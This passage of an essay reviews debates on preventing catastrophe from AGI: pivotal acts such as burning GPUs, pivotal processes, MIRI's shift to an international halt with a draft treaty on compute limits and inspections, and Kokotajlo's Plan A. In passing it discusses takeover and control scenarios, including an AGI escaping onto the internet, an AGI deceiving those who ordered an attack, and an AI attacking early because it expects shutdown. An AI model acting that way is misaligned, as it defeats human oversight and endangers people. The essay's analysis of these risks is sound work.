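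The plan assumes that AGI could cause extinction and that, if the first group to build AGI makes it safe but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. Critch accepts both premises, except that he would write that "the world allows" the other projects to continue, not that the group does. But he argues that it doesn't follow that the first group should attack its rivals' hardware. He expects that well before AGI, a company will probably have surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology, so the company need not do everything alone at the last minute.

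He thinks humanity should have ways to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has escaped onto the internet, but he objects to AGI developers planning to build them. Departing employees would tell other companies about the plan. Those companies would fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. The AGI might also be deceiving the people who ordered the attack. The other companies' fear is a harm beyond the moral hazard that Yudkowsky had described on Arbital, because it would increase risk-taking even if the planners were entirely honest and never acted.

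Critch's predictions about the plan's effects are plausible, but he offers no case of a laboratory that suffered them, and he says that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't appear to hold the view. His logical point is stronger. It refutes the inference, though not necessarily the position of the people who make it. One reader replied that they were not committing a fallacy but were much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, and wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Telling people that something is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they have no way to make the United Nations care.

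### The pivotal process

In June 2022 Critch proposed an alternative, which he called a pivotal process. He agreed with Yudkowsky that humanity needed a large change of direction and that no AI could be both weak and decisive. But unlike Yudkowsky, he concluded that because it is so dangerous for a single person, company or AI to bring about the whole change, many of them should each bring about a part.

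His example was an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet much more secure and could shut down equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, approved and installed parts of it. Critch didn't predict that such a process would succeed, but he thought it would be safer than a pivotal act because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier because it would alarm fewer people and would not require a laboratory staffed by people willing to act as villains.

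Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded milder only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer, what would happen to countries that refused, and how anyone could be sure the enforcers would stay friendly to the public. He wrote that he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

This demand is fair, since a system that can switch off any computer on Earth is coercive whoever installs it. But the two plans still differ, because states that agree to inspections can negotiate limits, withdraw, or check one another, while the targets of a company's surprise attack cannot. Critch still had to explain how enforcement would work, and Yudkowsky had not shown that it doesn't matter who enforces.

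Bensinger welcomed pivotal processes as an option but worried about delay. Each extra participant adds a point where the plan can fail, and he expected careful AGI projects to be slower than careless ones even without that delay. He also noted that "safer" can mean either causing less harm oneself or reducing harm overall. When American regulators blocked early Covid-19 tests, they reduced the harm that faulty tests might do, but the shortage did much more harm. A careful laboratory that refuses to act could likewise avoid causing a disaster and then suffer one that somebody else causes.

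Bensinger also objected to the stigma around discussing pivotal acts. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should want people to be able to discuss one openly. He estimated that if anything saves the future, there is about a 2–5% chance that it will be a pivotal process. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher on the other side of the exchange, gave about the same figure for pivotal acts.

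### Eighty small gains

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, published two days after Critch's proposal, Christiano rejected the shared assumption that anything has to be pivotal. He argued that aligned AI could reduce the danger in several ways at once. It could speed up alignment research, provide convincing evidence that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy", the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. He expected that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it would also be greatly accelerating alignment research. He thought people could check the results, because verifying an idea is much easier than inventing it in almost every field.

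Arbital's analogy of a deck of a hundred cards, ten of them red aces, partly supports him. Eighty small projects that each turn a different black ace red have the same combined effect as one pivotal act. The projects can happen in any order, and nobody has to control more than one of them.

The calculation changes if the projects overlap. Suppose each one picks an ace at random and paints it red, even if it is already red. On average, each attempt leaves 99% of the black aces black, so about 40 of the original 90 remain after eighty attempts (90 × 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 40). The chance of a good ending is then about 60%, and it would take about 219 attempts to match the pivotal act's 90%.

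The dealer also keeps dealing while the gains are being made. If there is a 1% risk of an ace appearing during each gain, the chance of completing all eighty first is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. Partial progress still helps if the ace comes early, because after forty non-overlapping gains half the aces are red. A single act that fails, by contrast, can leave the odds unchanged or make them worse.

Small gains can therefore replace a decisive act if enough of them exist, they add up, and there is time to make them.

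### A break or a steep slope

Kulveit thought the term "pivotal act" was misleading because it draws an artificial line between large actions and small ones. He thought it directs attention to heroic deeds and away from measures such as one with an 80% chance of making another 20% of AI developers take safety seriously each year. He compared the problem to running a nuclear power plant. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but most of a plant's safety comes from many layers of protection that keep one failure from leading to another.

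In *Continuity Assumptions*, also from June 2022, Kulveit traced the habit to a belief that AI will pass abruptly from one category to another, from weak to strong or from honest to expertly deceptive. He argued that if progress is continuous, however steep, there will be systems in between. Some will try to deceive their developers and do it badly, so the developers can study those attempts and will have more than one chance to get alignment right. He did not think this made the future safe, because people might align each system and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

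Bensinger replied that he did not believe change was sudden in general. He argued that an invention starts working at some particular time, and that general intelligence is useful in many fields at once, just as a method that multiplies two-digit and four-digit numbers also works on three-digit ones. He gave little weight to the absence of pivotal acts in earlier history because AGI would be new.

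A reader of Kulveit's essay tested the idea with an extreme case, a new algorithm that takes one day to reach a preschooler's level and another to reach superintelligence. Such progress is continuous, but that seems to be of little use. Kulveit answered that developers monitoring the system could still stop it at about human level, and might have good reason to if a smaller accident had already frightened people. The reader actually expected the process to take a year or two, and thought competition would prevent a pause even then.

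Continuous progress also doesn't determine the order of events that Yudkowsky's argument depends on. A dangerous ability may arrive before a useful one even if both grow smoothly. A critic of *AGI Ruin* would make a stronger case by naming a task that would make a large difference and that AI can perform before it is dangerous, so that others can examine the example.

### Speed, defence and evidence

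Much of the dispute therefore depends on facts about the world, and the speed of AI progress affects nearly all of them. If one system can gain overwhelming power within days, good AI in factories, offices and laboratories may not matter, and only something drastic done beforehand will help. If progress is slower, the first system able to overpower humanity will appear in a world that slightly weaker AIs have already transformed. Christiano argued that in such a world people should measure time by how much thinking gets done, since a few calendar years might contain centuries of research and negotiation.

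Speed matters less if attack is easier than defence. Christiano hoped for aligned AI as capable as unaligned AI, so that most of humanity could hold its own against a smaller group using the unaligned kind. Bensinger answered that equal ability is not enough when attackers have the advantage. Kulveit wanted to preserve the present situation, where no single AI can kill everyone. The reader who had proposed the two-day algorithm wanted that too, but doubted it was realistic. Defenders would have to prepare in time against engineered plagues, nuclear war, attacks on power grids and much else. They would also have to obey laws, persuade governments to pay for protection against hypothetical threats, and decide how far to trust their own AIs. Armed forces, for example, are unlikely to give an AI full access to nuclear computer systems to secure them.

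The reader added that humanity could probably survive most single failures, so the danger lay in two or three happening together. If, for illustration, there are seven defences and each has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all seven hold is about 48%, and the chance that at most one fails is about 85%. That leaves about a 15% chance of two or more failures, which is far too high to accept, even though it is far from certain doom.

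The first AI to attack also need not be one that is sure to win. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an AI that expects its developers to shut it down may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. A failed early attempt would warn defenders and give governments the kind of evidence that Critch and Christiano were counting on.

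Christiano thought that Yudkowsky underestimated governments. He argued that a laboratory with enough power to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, so states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence and respond strongly. He conceded that an international restriction on AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but thought it much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chances. In 2019 he had put the odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge at about even, and the response to Covid-19 had lowered his estimate. One of Critch's readers argued that a shock like the pandemic can change officials' priorities without making them wiser. In that reader's view, a vaccine maker that already had factories, trial designs and contacts at the regulator would have won approval much faster.

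## From a decisive act to an international halt, 2023–2026

By March 2023, nine months after that exchange, Yudkowsky was publicly asking governments for a far stronger restriction than Christiano had hoped for. An open letter had just called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he hadn't signed because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, under an agreement enforced by states. In the closing passage, he called for nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent such runs.

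The proposed international halt still relied on coercion, as burning all the GPUs would have, but states would use force openly to uphold a rule they had announced. That answers much of Critch's objection to companies secretly planning to attack their rivals. It also creates a danger of war between states.

### Why MIRI changed its plan

MIRI adopted the same goal in 2023 and explained why in a strategy update in January 2024. Nate Soares, its director at the time, had written in December 2020 that the research programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed". Even so, MIRI had until recently placed much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI than in a treaty, because a treaty was so obviously difficult. It came to favour a treaty for two reasons. It lost further hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-4 was more impressive than some of its staff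 had expected. The public and politicians also took the risk of extinction more seriously than it had thought they would. At a US Senate forum, for example, the majority leader opened by asking participants how likely they thought doomsday was.

MIRI thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) also describes the change as relative, saying that MIRI had become more pessimistic about alignment and somewhat more hopeful about an agreement to stop frontier development "for a very long time". By May 2024, MIRI had made a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development its stated objective.

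The evidence for the hopeful part of this was weak. A well-attended forum and a widely read article show that people are paying attention, which is far from accepting the sacrifices a halt would require. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, dissented in a footnote to the update, expecting more from technical work that could convince regulators and laboratories than from regulation within one to three years.

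According to another footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares both believe that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence, and should enhance human intelligence first. The update doesn't mention a Task AGI by name, but a Task AGI also needs alignment, so on this view nobody should now be trying to build one for a pivotal act.

Wei Dai thinks the older plans were bad even without the evidence that alignment is hard. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he argues that a small, secretive team could never find enough of the hidden problems to justify switching its AI on, so only a reckless team would do it. In the discussion under the post, he adds that burning all the GPUs would fail because everyone would start building new ones the next day. One participant replied that they would probably still want someone to carry out the plan if a method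 survived thorough checking and a fair process had settled who would govern its use. Another pointed out that MIRI is still working towards a pivotal act, since an international ban would be one.

### The draft agreement

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. Two months later, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Both would be the first members of its executive council, and each could veto any decision. A technical body would run the system day to day, and in an emergency its director could immediately change the limits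 for thirty days.

The draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
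| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The upper limit is below what developers had already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

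A second rule would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen of these Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore pass the lower threshold unnoticed but would find the upper one impractical.

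The draft also restricts research, which it presents as regrettable but necessary. It cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years (3⁴·² ≈ 100), and anyone could then train the equivalent of today's largest legal model without telling anybody. The coalition would therefore ban or supervise work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal, as would running existing chatbots. Companies could keep their chips if inspectors could monitor them.

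Verification would begin with finding the chips. A data centre with 100,000 chips is very hard to hide, but a cluster of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Inspectors would then use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. Governments would also monitor researchers' employment, interview them and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The number of researchers to watch is manageable, at perhaps 5,000 in the leading companies and a few hundred who are critical.

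The rules for surprise inspections have a weakness. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the executive council had agreed unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which the draft expects both countries to use anyway.

Another weakness is that the draft depends on acting early. Limits on training are enough only while existing models are too weak to do dangerous work without further training. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that they were still too weak. Once an AI can do much of the work of improving AI, inspectors also have to know what every large group of chips is being used for, which is much harder and may be impossible.

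### Is a halt easier than alignment?

MIRI's case that a halt would be easier or safer than alignment, the first condition of the double test, rests mainly on how hard alignment looks. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky had placed halting a technology among the plans that tend to need everybody's cooperation, and the draft partly confirms this. The draft estimates that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

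Since 2008, advanced AI has come to depend on chips that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Two determined governments could use these bottlenecks to restrict everyone else, so a halt no longer needs the consent of every country. This is the best reason to think that the plan could meet the first condition. That reason no longer holds if AI stops needing so many chips, and one of Dai's critics already believes that superintelligence will need good ideas more than computing power.

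The comparison also fails if alignment is easier than MIRI thinks. A commenter on the strategy update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, then made rapid progress after Einstein discarded the idea. This is a fair reason not to treat alignment as hopeless, though it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough before dangerous AI arrives.

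### What the time is for

A halt only postpones the problem unless people use the time. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and agreed on methods that work, and governments had established strong controls on misuse. They expect this could take decades. MIRI doesn't want the halt to be permanent, and wrote in its 2024 update that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

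Yudkowsky and Soares currently think the most promising use of the time provided by a halt is to make people smarter. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, compares alignment researchers to alchemists. An alchemist who thought he knew how to make gold was nearly always wrong and couldn't tell. Most sciences can survive such mistakes, but a mistake with superintelligence might kill everyone. People a step or two beyond Einstein might become so good at noticing their own errors that whatever they expected to work would work. They would also have ordinary human motives, which nobody knows how to give an AI. The proposal requires many such researchers and years or decades of work, so the AI companies must stop first.

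Enhancement also has a practical advantage for regulators. They may never be sure that an AI is safe enough to release, but MIRI thinks they could judge much more easily whether enhancement or uploading had succeeded.

The main difficulty is how long the halt would have to last. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, someone developing gene editing estimated that parents might be able to use it to have exceptionally intelligent children in five to eight years. If those children need another two decades to become researchers, the halt would have to last at least 25 years. Another commenter could barely imagine a ban, and could not imagine one that would stop reckless developers for even ten or twenty years. Enhancing adults would be faster, but nobody has shown how to do it.

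A different objection, from a critic of Dai's essay, is that existing geniuses mostly don't work on alignment and have probably done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so more of them might simply speed up both. A halt would block much of the dangerous work, but the enhanced researchers would still need good motives. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend choosing people who are visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly and giving them a well-designed institution to work in. They concede that people could reasonably fear a power grab, a moral hazard similar to that of a Task AGI.

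A halt followed by enhancement has large gaps as a "clear path to victory". But fifty uploaded researchers counted as a pivotal act on Arbital, despite the acknowledged possibility that they might fail. By that looser standard, this plan also qualifies, provided the halt lasts long enough.

### Slowing down and letting AI do the work

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, would use the time differently. His group's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes a verified agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until about 2040. He explains its four principles in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Countries ban the explosive progress that would come from AIs rapidly improving AI. Developers publish how they train their models. The agreement lets several companies and countries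 catch up with the leader. If the agreement collapses, everyone destroys the computing power built since it began, so that nobody can restart the race at a higher speed. To make that destruction possible without a war, the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada.

AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s and then pause at a level above the best human experts. By then only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs. Developers would first use AIs to monitor one another, then try to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, and finally put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. If they didn't succeed, the pause would continue.

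Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. He thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years. That amounts to 100 billion researcher-years every year, or 200,000 times the output of the fifty uploads in Arbital's example. This output would help only if the AIs were trustworthy, which MIRI doubts. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because the first systems able to automate it may be neither aligned nor controllable. Early AGIs might also be unable to solve alignment quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance, but building them brings a greater risk of catastrophic misalignment.

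The group puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. He defends it as the least bad plan he knows. Plan A gives a fuller account than MIRI's proposal of how the world gets from an agreement to aligned superintelligence, but it involves building much more dangerous systems on the way.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes only part of the route. His March 2025 essay *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* argues for aiming at intermediate goals, such as a global pause, enhanced human researchers or AIs that can safely do alignment work. In a companion essay, *AI for AI Safety*, he looks for a period in which AIs are strong enough to help greatly with safety but still too weak to overpower people who take precautions. Yudkowsky's argument against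 weak pivotal acts implies that no such period will be long enough to matter.

Carlsmith wants to use AI labour to improve three things: safety techniques, the ability to judge risks, and the ability to hold back when the risks are too high. He discusses the last in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. His approach fits the definition of a pivotal act better than the demand for a clear path, because reaching a waystation can greatly improve the odds while leaving the rest of the route unknown. He also raises the good question of why MIRI would expect enhanced humans to solve alignment if well-aligned AI researchers would fail.

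### Could governments agree?

Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as people suppose. She points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all say AI is very dangerous, and that they have extraordinary wealth and influence. She asks what would stop them if they decided together to pause, and why they couldn't win over the other people they needed, including China's leader. She gives no evidence that such an attempt would succeed, but her challenge shifts the burden of proof onto those who call coordination impossible without saying which step would fail.

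Part of this happened five months later. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 and the other three backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Supporting a slowdown is much easier than stopping, however, and Amodei opposes a general pause. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the companies shape the rules for their own benefit.

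Amodei's wait applies at one step and could recur, whereas Arbital claims that a careful project takes at least 50% or two years longer in total than a careless one, whichever is less. One wait looks small by comparison, but four would add eight to twelve months. Whether that is enough depends on what developers find during each wait and whether they stop when they find a problem. Kokotajlo, speaking before Amodei made the proposal, thought a few months would be nowhere near enough to solve alignment itself.

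Talks between the United States and China have produced less than either plan needs. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary said the two sides had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

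None of this limits training, counts chips or admits inspectors. But Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding hard limits later, and an incident channel is a plausible first step. The two governments are willing to discuss the subject, though the talks don't yet show that either would make concessions.

### Few hands or many

An agreement that delays superintelligence also postpones the question of who should direct one that obeys people. Scher and colleagues estimate that on the current course, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Some writers on AI risk nevertheless think a small group would be safer than wide access. If millions of people had AIs that could invent weapons or build stronger AIs, society would need a defence against every weapon they devised, and a single weapon without a defence might destroy it. Monitoring everyone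 closely enough to prevent this would also concentrate power in a small group.

The case for spreading control of AI starts from the fact that governments have had to care about their citizens partly because they depend on their citizens' work. Kokotajlo fears that they will have less reason to once AI does all the jobs and citizens are "just mouths to feed". A ruler with an obedient superintelligence might still be generous, since he would give up almost nothing, but nobody could force him to be. Plan A would spread AI widely up to the level of human experts and pause there. People would then have to decide whether a few or many should control more capable AI before anyone develops it.
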